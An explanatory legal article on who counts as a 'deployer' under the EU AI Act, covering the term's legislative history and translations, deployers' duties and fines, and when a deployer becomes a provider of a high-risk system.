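# "Deployer" in the EU AI Act: who it covers, what it must do, and when it becomes a provider

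## What is a deployer, and why did the word replace "user"?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. It assigns duties to companies, authorities and people according to their role in an AI system's life cycle. One of those roles is the "deployer", an organisation, or a person acting professionally, that uses an AI system.

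A bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, and its loan officers look at the score before they approve or refuse a loan. The software company is the "provider" because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The bank is the "deployer" because it uses the system in its business. The loan applicant has neither role, although the score may decide whether they get a mortgage. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines both terms, along with "operator", which causes a good deal of confusion. Under Article 3(8), "operator" covers all the regulated roles: providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives (persons or firms in the EU that act for a provider under a written mandate). *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (Fabiano, 2025) maps the whole Act around these six roles. The bank and the software company are both operators,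 so a sentence about "the operator" could refer to either.

The Act's Annex III lists scoring individuals' creditworthiness as a sensitive use. That makes the bank's system "high-risk", the class of permitted systems with the heaviest duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed those duties; it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment did not change the definitions of provider and deployer.

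The bank deploys a system, which the Act distinguishes from a model. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, is a trained component that can perform many tasks and be built into many products. A system is the usable product, such as a chatbot or a scoring tool. The definition of "deployer" in Article 3(4) covers only systems, so nobody is the deployer of a model alone. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot around a laboratory's language model and puts the chatbot on the market is a provider of that chatbot.

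People in the AI industry use "deploy" differently. They say a laboratory "deploys" its chatbot when it opens it to the public, but under the Act the laboratory is then usually the provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover almost exactly this case, stating that a company that offers a chatbot, image generator or AI agent on the EU market under its own name is a provider, whether or not it charges money and wherever it is based. A law firm that subscribes to the chatbot is a deployer, and so is the laboratory when its own staff use the chatbot for their work.

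### The definition, phrase by phrase

Any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" can be a deployer under Article 3(4). That includes a self-employed translator, a ministry, a hospital or a charity.

The person or body must be "using an AI system". Building or selling a system falls under other roles, and merely being subject to its use is not a role. When a bank uses a scoring system to assess a loan applicant, the bank is the one using it. According to Recital 13 of the Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 13* (2024), the use of a system may affect persons other than the deployer, depending on the type of system.

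The use must also be "under its authority" and not part of "a personal non-professional activity". Most of the hard cases depend on what "authority" means or how broadly the personal-use exception applies.

### What counts as authority

Article 3 does not define "authority", but the Commission interprets the word in paragraphs 12 to 17 of its guidelines of 20 July 2026, C(2026) 5054. The guidelines explain Article 50, which is about telling people that they are talking to a machine or looking at a deep fake. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can definitively interpret the Act. But the definitions in Article 3 apply to the whole regulation, so the bank's lawyers have good reason to expect the same interpretation for a credit-scoring system.

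The Commission takes authority to mean "assuming responsibility over the decision to deploy the system" and over how it is actually used, including the use of its outputs. Authority does not require technical control. The bank's scoring system may run on the software company's servers, where the bank's engineers cannot access it. The bank still has authority over the system because it chose to adopt it, chose which loans to use it for, and tells its officers how much weight to give the score.

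Whether a company is a deployer seems to depend on who in fact decides "for what purposes and how to use the AI system", even if a contract disclaims responsibility. The phrase "assuming responsibility" is slightly awkward because it could suggest that such a disclaimer would work. The Commission adds that the same test applies in decentralised workflows and corporate groups, but gives no example. If a parent company buys the licence and a subsidiary does the lending, the deployer is presumably whichever company decided the purposes and manner of use, which could be both.

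When a loan officer uses an AI system for a bank, the bank is fairly clearly the only deployer. The Commission treats use by employees acting under an organisation's instructions and control as the organisation's own use, and it gives animators, web designers, content creators and journalists as examples. The same applies to outsiders who operate the system on the organisation's behalf and under its responsibility and control. For example, a newspaper remains the deployer when a freelance editor drafts articles with its AI tool under its direction.

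A company that merely orders an advertisement from an agency, and neither decides nor controls whether and how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya highlights this example for advertisers in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). A client whose brief requires the agency to generate a spokesperson's face with a particular tool, and who approves each version, has begun to make the decisions that the Commission associates with authority. The guidelines do not specify the point at which such a client becomes a deployer.

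Hosting services, online platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's AI-generated content are not deployers either, since they had no authority over the use of the system that made it. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve labels and markings, but the AI Act does not require it. Other laws, such as the Digital Services Act, may demand more. Labelling content does not make someone a deployer. For example, a television channel that shows a private person's deep fake and labels it as one has not used the AI system.

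The Act covers providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are located, according to the text of Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It covers a deployer outside the EU when people use the system's output in the EU. For the Article 50 duties, the Commission narrows this to cases in which the deployer foresees that the output will circulate in the EU, for instance because it directs or authorises distribution there. Its example is a foreign company that makes a deep fake of a celebrity for an advertisement shown in the EU. Posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet is also enough. The duties do not apply only where the content reaches European audiences through channels that the deployer could neither foresee nor control.

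One firm can be both the provider and the deployer of the same system. A company that develops an image generator in-house and makes deep fakes with it must mark the output in machine-readable form, as Article 50 requires of providers, and visibly label the deep fakes, as it requires of deployers. A firm can be a provider without selling anything, because "putting into service" under Article 3(11) includes supplying a system for one's own use. A bank that builds its own scoring system and uses it under its own name is therefore a provider from the start, and a bank that alters a system it bought may become one later.

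### The exception for personal use

A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is not a deployer, because Article 3(4) excludes use "in the course of a personal non-professional activity" from the definition. Article 2(10), which deals with the Act's scope, also exempts "deployers who are natural persons" from their obligations when their activity is "purely personal, non-professional". Taken literally, Article 2(10) exempts people who are not deployers under Article 3(4).

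In paragraph 19 of the guidelines, the Commission reads "purely" to mean that the person must act in a capacity that is both personal and non-professional. Article 3(4) already requires both, so on this reading the two provisions set much the same test, even though "purely" might suggest a stricter one.

The Commission treats an activity as professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it, or if it otherwise belongs to a business, trade, occupation or freelance practice. Someone who earns advertising income from AI-generated videos every month is therefore acting professionally, even without a registered company. Someone who sells one AI-generated picture to a neighbour probably is not, because the benefit is not regular. The Commission's examples of exempt people include those who make deep fakes of members of their household, students who have AI write their homework,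 and individuals who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media.

A person who acts on behalf of a professional deployer, such as a loan officer working from home on the bank's instructions, cannot rely on the exception. The position is less clear if the officer breaks the bank's rules by pasting an applicant's file into a private chatbot account. The use is professional, but the bank did not decide to deploy the chatbot. None of the Commission's examples on authority deals with this kind of unauthorised use.

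The exception applies to the person using the system, not to its provider. In the Commission's example, someone who puts deep fakes on a family Christmas card does not have to label them, but the provider of the image generator must still mark them in a machine-readable way. In the social-media example, if a private individual posts a convincing deep fake of a politician, the individual is exempt and the platform is not a deployer, so the only remaining Article 50 duty is the provider's invisible marking. Any duty to show viewers a label has to come from another law.

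### From "user" to "deployer"

The Commission adopted its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021 (Council of the EU, *Fourth Presidency compromise text*, 2022). Under that proposal, the bank would have been a "user". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each prepared their own version before negotiating a common text.

The word "deployer" entered Parliament's texts gradually. In spring 2022, four members of the Legal Affairs Committee proposed an amendment that used both words in the same recital (European Parliament, 2022). Under it, "users" should be able to interpret a system's output easily, while "deployers" of general-purpose systems should receive enough information to run their own tests. An amendment before the transport committee on 4 May 2022 defined an "end-user" as a natural person who uses the system under the authority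 of the deployer, through employment, contract or agreement (Parltrack, 2022). In the bank, that would be the loan officer. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), dated 12 September, still used "providers, users and affected persons" in its description of AI literacy. The final Act defines AI literacy in very similar terms, but with "deployers" instead of "users".

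The full Parliament adopted the change on 14 June 2023. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, shows Parliament's amendments beside the Commission's wording. Amendment 172 changes the definition only by replacing "user" with "deployer" and dropping a comma. Further amendments make the same replacement in the definitions of operator, putting into service and instructions for use. The new name therefore didn't change who was covered, since the Commission's "user" already included the bank and excluded the person at home.

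The Council kept the word "user" but changed its definition. Its user was the person or body "under whose authority the system is used", according to Yesiltuna (2026), who compares the texts in a blog post for a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. This describes the bank better than the Commission's phrase does, because the loan officer uses the system under the bank's authority. The Council's definition also had no exception for personal use, while Parliament's did. This may be why the final Act deals with personal use twice, in the definition and in the article on scope.

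The final text of Article 3(4) uses Parliament's word, "deployer", with the Commission's 2021 definition of "user" almost unchanged. Parliament had also wanted to define "affected person" as anyone subject to or otherwise affected by an AI system. Article 3 as adopted uses that term but defines neither it nor "end-user".

Yesiltuna quotes a justification for the change from the legislative records: "Deployer is the term that is used in the AI community." The other reason given was that "user" would overlap and conflict with other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Yesiltuna calls this justification accurate but incomplete. The objection to the GDPR reason is strong, because the GDPR does not define "user" and the word appears nowhere in its articles and only three times in its recitals. The claim about the AI community's usage is also questionable,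 since a laboratory that "deploys" a chatbot is usually a provider under the Act.

Yesiltuna finds a better reason in product-safety law. The AI Act draws on the New Legislative Framework, the common set of EU rules under which products from toys to machines get their CE mark, and laws in and around that framework already use their own terms for people who use products. The Market Surveillance Regulation refers to an "end user", the Machinery Regulation to a "professional user", and the General Product Safety Regulation to a "consumer". The two regulations on medical devices and on in vitro diagnostics refer to a "user". These terms could clash with the AI Act's in, for example, a hospital with an AI system for reading X-rays. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, the user is the healthcare professional or lay person who uses the device, in this case the radiologist. Under the Commission's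 2021 draft of the AI Act, the user of the same system would have been the hospital. This explanation is Yesiltuna's inference about the legislators' aims, and the justification quoted from the records does not mention product safety. Still, the explanation identifies real conflicts, which the reference to the GDPR does not.

Parliament's environment and public health committee was also worried about healthcare. In an opinion that Yesiltuna cites, it proposed a separate definition of "end recipients", reasoning that doctors and patients have very different relationships to a medical AI system. The single word "user" would have encouraged readers to treat doctors and patients as the same.

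### Twenty-four names for one role

"Deployer" was close to a new word in EU law. Yesiltuna found it in only one earlier instrument, a recital of the Payment Services Directive. The translators had little to go on, and they went in different directions:

| Language | Term | Approximate sense |
|---|---|---|
| German | Betreiber | operator, one who runs something |
| French | déployeur | deployer |
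| Italian | deployer | the English word, borrowed |
| Spanish | responsable del despliegue | the one responsible for deployment |
| Portuguese | responsável pela implantação | the one responsible for implementation |
| Croatian | subjekt koji uvodi sustav | the subject that introduces the system |
| Dutch | gebruiksverantwoordelijke | the one responsible for use |

The German term for "deployer", *Betreiber*, is the most likely to cause mistakes. It is an established word in German technical law, and dictionaries commonly translate it as "operator". But in the Act, "operator" is a broader term, defined in Article 3(8), and its German equivalent is *Akteur*. If a German bank has a memo on its *Betreiberpflichten* translated into English, the translator should write "deployer obligations". "Operator obligations" would make the memo seem to concern the software company as well.

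The Dutch text first used *exploitant*. The final term follows the pattern of *verwerkingsverantwoordelijke*, the Dutch word for a data controller, which under the GDPR is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. The parallel is apt because the Commission's test for authority over an AI system, based on who decides how and for what purposes to use it, is close to the GDPR's test for a controller. The Commission doesn't make this comparison in those paragraphs. Yesiltuna, who is concerned with how to translate "deployer" into Turkish, favours terms that follow the Dutch or the Spanish and Portuguese pattern because they emphasise the responsibility that comes with use.

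All the language versions are equally authentic, so none is legally a translation of the English. The EU has 24 official languages, and a regulation binds people directly in every member state, so citizens and courts must be able to rely on the text in their own language. Yesiltuna describes this as a necessary legal fiction, since drafters usually work in English or French and the other texts follow. The same rule covers amendments such as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), whose official EU record lists 24 language versions. When versions seem to diverge, the Court of Justice compares them and considers the purpose and general scheme of the law. A company therefore cannot argue that *Betreiber* has its usual, perhaps narrower, meaning from German plant-safety law, or that "deployer" means whoever released the software.

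## What must a deployer do, and what is left to the provider?

The provider is responsible for an AI system's design, testing and documentation, and the deployer for how it uses the system in its own setting. The Act divides responsibility this way because risks come from both a system's design and the way people use it, and a deployer may notice dangers in its setting that the provider could not foresee (Recital 93, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*). The company that sells the bank its credit-scoring software can test it on thousands of old loans, but it can't know whether the bank's loan officers will ever overrule the score.

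Most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems and, as of 6 December 2026, do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems connected with products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The prohibitions, the literacy duty and the transparency duties already apply.

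| Duty | Who bears it | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy | Both | 4 | 2 February 2025; new wording 27 July 2026 |
| Avoid prohibited practices | Both | 5 | 2 February 2025; newest ban 2 December 2026 |
| Disclose that a chatbot is a machine | Provider | 50(1) | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output in machine-readable form | Provider | 50(2) | 2 August 2026; older systems 2 December 2026 |
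| Disclose emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Deployer | 50(3) | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deep fakes and certain texts | Deployer | 50(4) | 2 August 2026 |
| Design, test and document a high-risk system | Provider | 8–17 | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Assess conformity; register the system | Provider | 43, 49 | Formally 2 August 2026 |
| Use and oversee a high-risk system properly | Deployer | 26 | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
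| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | Some deployers | 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain a decision to the person affected | Deployer | 86 | Formally 2 August 2026 |

### Using a high-risk system

The software company must do most of its work before the bank scores its first applicant. Articles 8 to 15 require it to manage risks throughout the system's life, check its training and testing data, and write technical documentation and instructions. The system must also log events automatically, allow human oversight, and be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. Article 17 adds a quality management system, which means written procedures for keeping products compliant. Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes the company responsible for the system's compliance and requires it to put its name on the system or the accompanying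 documents.

The credit-scoring provider then carries out the conformity assessment under Article 43 itself, because among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. It also registers itself and the system in an EU database under Article 49. The bank does not repeat any of this work.

The bank's first duty is to take technical and organisational measures to follow the system's instructions for use, under Article 26(1), reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. The provider therefore determines much of what the deployer has to do, and vague instructions make the duty vague. If the instructions limit the system to consumer loans, for example, the bank should not score business loans with it.

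Article 26(2) requires the bank to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output or stop it. A loan officer whose manager penalises every departure from the score gets little use from an override button and arguably lacks the "authority" that Article 26 requires. The Act does not specify how much training is enough. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and VDE, the German electrical engineering association, expected guidance on certain deployer duties in 2026.

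Under Article 10, the provider is responsible for the data used to train the system. The bank must ensure that the data it feeds in, to the extent that it controls them, are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. A bank that submits income figures from three years ago may breach this duty even if the model is excellent. If the software company fetches payment histories directly from a credit bureau, the bank probably does not control that part of the input.

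The bank must also monitor the system and pass relevant information back to the provider. If it suspects that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. This authority enforces the Act, and for a bank it is normally the financial supervisor. After a serious incident, the bank must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 3 includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights in its definition of a serious incident. A score that led the bank to refuse people unlawfully because of their ethnic origin could therefore be a serious incident.

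A financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law fulfils "the monitoring obligation" in the first subparagraph of Article 26(5). This does not seem to cover the duties to suspend and to report, although a bank might argue that it does because they are in the same subparagraph. Suspending a system is not monitoring it, and general governance rules would not necessarily lead a bank to warn the software company.

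Article 12 requires the provider to build automatic logging into the system. The bank must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. As a financial institution, it keeps them with its other regulatory documents. If the system runs on the software company's servers, the company might hold the logs instead, and it has a similar duty under Article 19.

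Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform the workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to it. The bank's loan officers use the scoring system but are not subject to it, so the bank does not have to notify them unless the system also rates their performance. Article 26(11) requires the bank to tell loan applicants that they are subject to the system, even when an officer makes the final decision, because the duty also covers systems that only assist in decisions about people.

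Some of the duties in Article 26 do not apply to a private bank. Public authorities must register their use of Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure, and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database. Police who use facial recognition to search recorded footage for a particular suspect must request authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence.

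### The impact assessment and the right to an explanation

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Public bodies and private entities providing public services must do this for all Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure. Any other deployer must do it if it uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The bank therefore needs an assessment for its scoring system, while an ordinary private company with a hiring tool does not.

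activemind.legal's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must contain. The bank must describe how it will use the score in its lending process, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must then identify the specific risks of harm to those groups, describe its human oversight, and plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. When it assesses the risks, the bank must take account of the provider's information. If the software company reported lower accuracy for applicants with short credit histories, for example, the bank would have to work out who those applicants are among its own customers, perhaps young people and recent immigrants, and what a wrong refusal would mean for them.

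The bank must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. It can rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, but it must update the information when circumstances change. The GDPR often requires a separate data protection impact assessment of the same system, and Article 26(9) requires the bank to use the provider's information for it. Since the Omnibus, the bank may cross-refer to the data protection assessment or copy parts of it where they already meet an Article 27 duty. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, must also supply a questionnaire template. These changes reduce paperwork, but the bank must still assess all the same matters.

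National authorities may be able to require stricter scrutiny before deployment than the Act does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, an article on public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, whereas the Act fully harmonises the provider's duties so that AI products can circulate freely across the EU. On this argument, a member state could make a public hospital examine its use of a system more thoroughly, but could not impose its own design requirements on the manufacturer.

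If the bank refuses a loan, the applicant may have a right to an explanation under Article 86. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian communications regulator, says the deployer must have based its decision on the output of an Annex III system, again with an exception for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It cannot simply refer the applicant to the software company, though it will probably depend on that company's documentation. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output.

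### When the high-risk duties begin

The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 43, 49 and 86 are outside those sections, so they formally apply from 2 August 2026, the general date in Article 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. An applicant refused a loan today might therefore try to invoke Article 86.

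The attempt would probably fail. Article 6, which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, is itself in a postponed section. The applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that the legislators left Article 86 alone. But the amended Article 111(2) also exempts operators from all of the Act except the prohibitions in Article 5 if their high-risk systems reached the market or entered service before the high-risk rules apply. The exemption lasts until those systems undergo significant design changes.

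This exemption covers deployers because they are operators, and it could matter long after 2027. If the software company first sells its system in spring 2027, the bank may have no Article 26 duties for it in 2028, provided the design does not change significantly. Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model, so another bank could buy the unchanged product in 2029 and also be exempt. The exemption's practical effect depends on how often providers redesign their systems. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Commission states in its transparency guidelines that the exemption does not affect Article 50.

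The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, based on a list of the Act's provisions that omits Article 26. A factory whose machine has an AI safety component may therefore never have the deployer duties described above for that machine.

### Duties for every deployer

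Article 4 applies to the bank whether it uses a scoring system or a chatbot for drafting emails. The original text required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus instead requires them to take "measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they don't have to guarantee any individual's level. The measures must take account of employees' knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people whom the system will affect. A bank that does nothing still breaches Article 4, but one loan officer's ignorance is now only weak evidence of a breach.

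The new Article 4a lets deployers process data that the GDPR protects especially strictly, such as data on ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The bank may want to use such data to compare scores across ethnic groups, but Article 4a does not oblige it to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems already had a legal basis for this processing, and the Omnibus extends it to deployers and to other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary to find and correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the task. The bank must also secure the data, record its reasons, delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and keep other parties from accessing them, which could be difficult if the scoring system runs on the software company's servers. Article 4a also refers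 to "providers and deployers of other AI systems and models", although Article 3(4) recognises deployers only of systems.

Article 5 prohibits some uses altogether. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. If the bank used software in its call centre to infer employees' emotions from their voices, the bank would normally breach Article 5 as a deployer, regardless of what the seller had promised.

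The ninth prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A provider breaches it by marketing a system that either is intended to generate such material, or can foreseeably and reproducibly do so without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaches it only by using a system "for the purpose of" generating or manipulating such material.

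An advertising agency may therefore use a poorly protected image generator for product pictures, even though the generator's provider should not have marketed it in that state. The agency commits no breach if the generator accidentally produces a prohibited image, but deliberately circumventing a lawful generator's safeguards to undress a colleague in a photograph is a breach. A private individual who does the same at home falls under the exception for personal use, but criminal law may still apply.

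If the bank buys a customer-service chatbot, Article 50 requires the chatbot's provider to design it to tell users that it is a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marking.

The bank itself must tell people when it uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. Biometric categorisation means using people's faces or other biometric data to sort them by characteristics such as age. If the bank's call-centre software infers customers' emotions from their voices, the bank must tell callers by the time the analysis begins. This duty does not apply to lawful uses in detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

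People must be able to perceive the deployer's label on a deep fake without special tools. The European Commission gives the example of a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results, so the bank would have to label such a video even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. The definition of a deep fake refers to "existing" persons, objects and places, but the Commission includes realistic ones that could plausibly exist. This stretches the wording, although an invented customer praising the bank's mortgages could mislead viewers. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the deployer may disclose the deep fake in a way that does not spoil the work.

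The labelling duty for text is narrower, covering only AI-generated or manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission's examples include investor information in a listed company's reports. The bank does not need a label if someone has reviewed the substance of the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least check the facts, so a spelling check is not enough. The bank loses the exception if it uses AI to substantially rewrite a passage after the review.

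### Fines

The highest fines are for prohibited practices, with a ceiling of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover under Article 99(3) (Eduverse, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*). Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this ceiling also applies to the new ban on intimate images. The ceiling is €15 million or 3% for breaching the duties listed in Article 99(4), and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. The higher of the two figures normally applies to a company, and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises. The Omnibus extended the lower ceiling to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, but not for prohibited practices.

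The €15 million ceiling in Article 99(4) applies to breaches of deployers' duties under Articles 26 and 50. It does not cover AI literacy under Article 4, the impact assessment under Article 27 or the explanation under Article 86. A bank that skips its impact assessment may still face a penalty, because Article 99(1) requires member states to provide penalties for any infringement by an operator. The size of that penalty depends on national law.

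The rules on fines are different for deployers under the AI Office's direct supervision. The Office supervises certain systems, including many whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It has power over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. Under the new Article 75c, the Office can impose fines up to the €15 million or 3% ceiling for breaches of any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99(4). An AI laboratory that neglects AI literacy among staff using its own chatbot could therefore face a fine up to that ceiling, while a bank with the same failing would face whatever penalty its member state has set.

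## When does a deployer become the provider of a high-risk system?

A bank that uses its credit-scoring system as sold is only a deployer. Under Article 25(1) it also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any one of three things. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list them for deployers, importers, distributors and other third parties:

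- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Article 25 is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so the Digital Omnibus postponed it to the same dates as the deployer's duties in Article 26.

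Rebranding is the simplest case. If the bank renames the scoring system and sells it to smaller banks as its own product, it becomes the provider even if it doesn't change the code. The Act doesn't require a sale, so a bank logo on the loan officers' login page might be enough. The bank and the software company can agree by contract that the software company keeps the provider's duties, but Article 25 allows this only for rebranding, not for a substantial modification or a change of purpose.

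### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification must occur after a system reaches the market or enters service, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight, or change the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

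"Affects" is broad enough to cover improvements. A change that makes a credit score more accurate for older applicants arguably affects compliance with the accuracy requirement, though nobody is worse off. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the concept to EU product-safety law, where the test in the Commission's "Blue Guide" is narrower. There, an unforeseen change makes a new product only if the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased, and software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Schnurr wants the Commission to draw on this approach and keep routine updates outside the rule.

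The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave the series support or input. CERRE states that they are not responsible for the content. Still, companies that sell AI products and update them often would benefit from a narrow definition.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer keeps using the system and does not pass it on. The same paragraph exempts changes to a system that continues to learn in use, if the provider determined those changes in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. A credit-scoring system that adjusts itself every month as customers repay their loans can therefore keep doing so within the limits that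 the provider assessed. The exemption does not cover changes beyond those limits.

Article 43(4) mentions only systems that learn, but other planned changes are not substantial modifications either, because Article 3(23) excludes any change the provider foresaw in the initial conformity assessment. This gives providers a good deal of influence over their customers' legal position. Schnurr points out that a provider can spare its customers later reassessments by assessing its system for a wide range of uses and settings.

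The definition of substantial modification is hard to apply to older systems. Systems on the market before the high-risk rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, and Recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A bank that rebuilds an exempt system in 2028 could therefore end the exemption and become the provider at the same time. But the software company may never have done a conformity assessment for that system, in which case there is no record of foreseen changes to compare the bank's changes with.

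### What the new provider takes on, and what help it gets

The new provider takes on the duties in Article 16, including the technical documentation, the quality management system, the conformity assessment and registration. If it uses the system itself, it also remains a deployer. Schnurr notes that under the Blue Guide a company does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect, which could save considerable work when the change is small.

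Under Article 25(2), the original provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system". The software company is still the provider of the copies that other banks use unchanged. It must cooperate closely with the bank that altered its copy and give it the necessary information, reasonably expected technical access, and other assistance, particularly for the conformity assessment. For example, the bank cannot document the training data unless the software company describes it.

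The Act does not specify which documents or what kind of access the original provider must supply, and Article 25(5) protects the original provider's trade secrets. Schnurr also finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider about the change. A software company could therefore be unaware that a customer has become a provider until the customer asks for the company's files.

The original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. This option suits the seller of a general-purpose assistant, but it does not seem to help the seller of a credit-scoring or hiring tool, because that tool is already high-risk and so a customer cannot change it into a high-risk system.

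Read literally, Article 25(2) does not apply at all when the original provider has imposed such a ban. Even the sentence that releases that provider from its role would not apply, so the system would have two providers and the original one would be put at a disadvantage for its caution. However, the exemption mentions only the obligation to hand over documentation, so the legislators probably meant to remove just the duty to help the new provider.

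A seller with a valid ban on high-risk use under Article 25(2) may still have to help a customer that builds its system into a high-risk product. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and assistance that the provider needs. It contains no exception for suppliers that have banned high-risk use. Schnurr considers it unclear whether such a seller could owe help under Article 25(4).

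### A hiring tool that the customer changes

In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a high-risk system that screens job applications. The vendor has assessed it for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a defined competency profile. The retailer's HR department also sets it up to evaluate existing employees for promotion, and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model. The department then adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings and recommends who would fit the position.

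Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor did not anticipate it, which seems right. Promotion is a separate use in Annex III, so the assessed purpose has changed. The new data and the video analysis also affect compliance, because the vendor's accuracy tests covered neither. The retailer becomes the provider and needs a new conformity assessment. If the video feature inferred candidates' emotions from their faces, the prohibition on emotion recognition in the workplace could also apply.

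The case is harder if the retailer adds no data or functions but uses the tool for every job it advertises, from cashier to accountant. Recruitment is still the listed use, and Schnurr leaves open whether an expansion within one listed use is large enough to count. The definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12) includes "the specific context and conditions of use", which favours the view that ranking accountants is a new purpose if the instructions mention only shop jobs. On the other hand, the retailer has not altered the tool and may only have broken the instructions, which breaches a deployer's duties under Article 26(1) but does not make it a provider. If the retailer formally adopted the tool for all jobs, a provider's duties would fit the risk better than a deployer's, since nobody has tested whether a profile for shop assistants can identify a good accountant.

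In another variant, the HR department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind, but the model's accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for this retraining and assessed its limits, the retailer remains a deployer. If not, even a small shift could count as "affecting" compliance and make the retailer a provider, depending on how strictly one reads that word.

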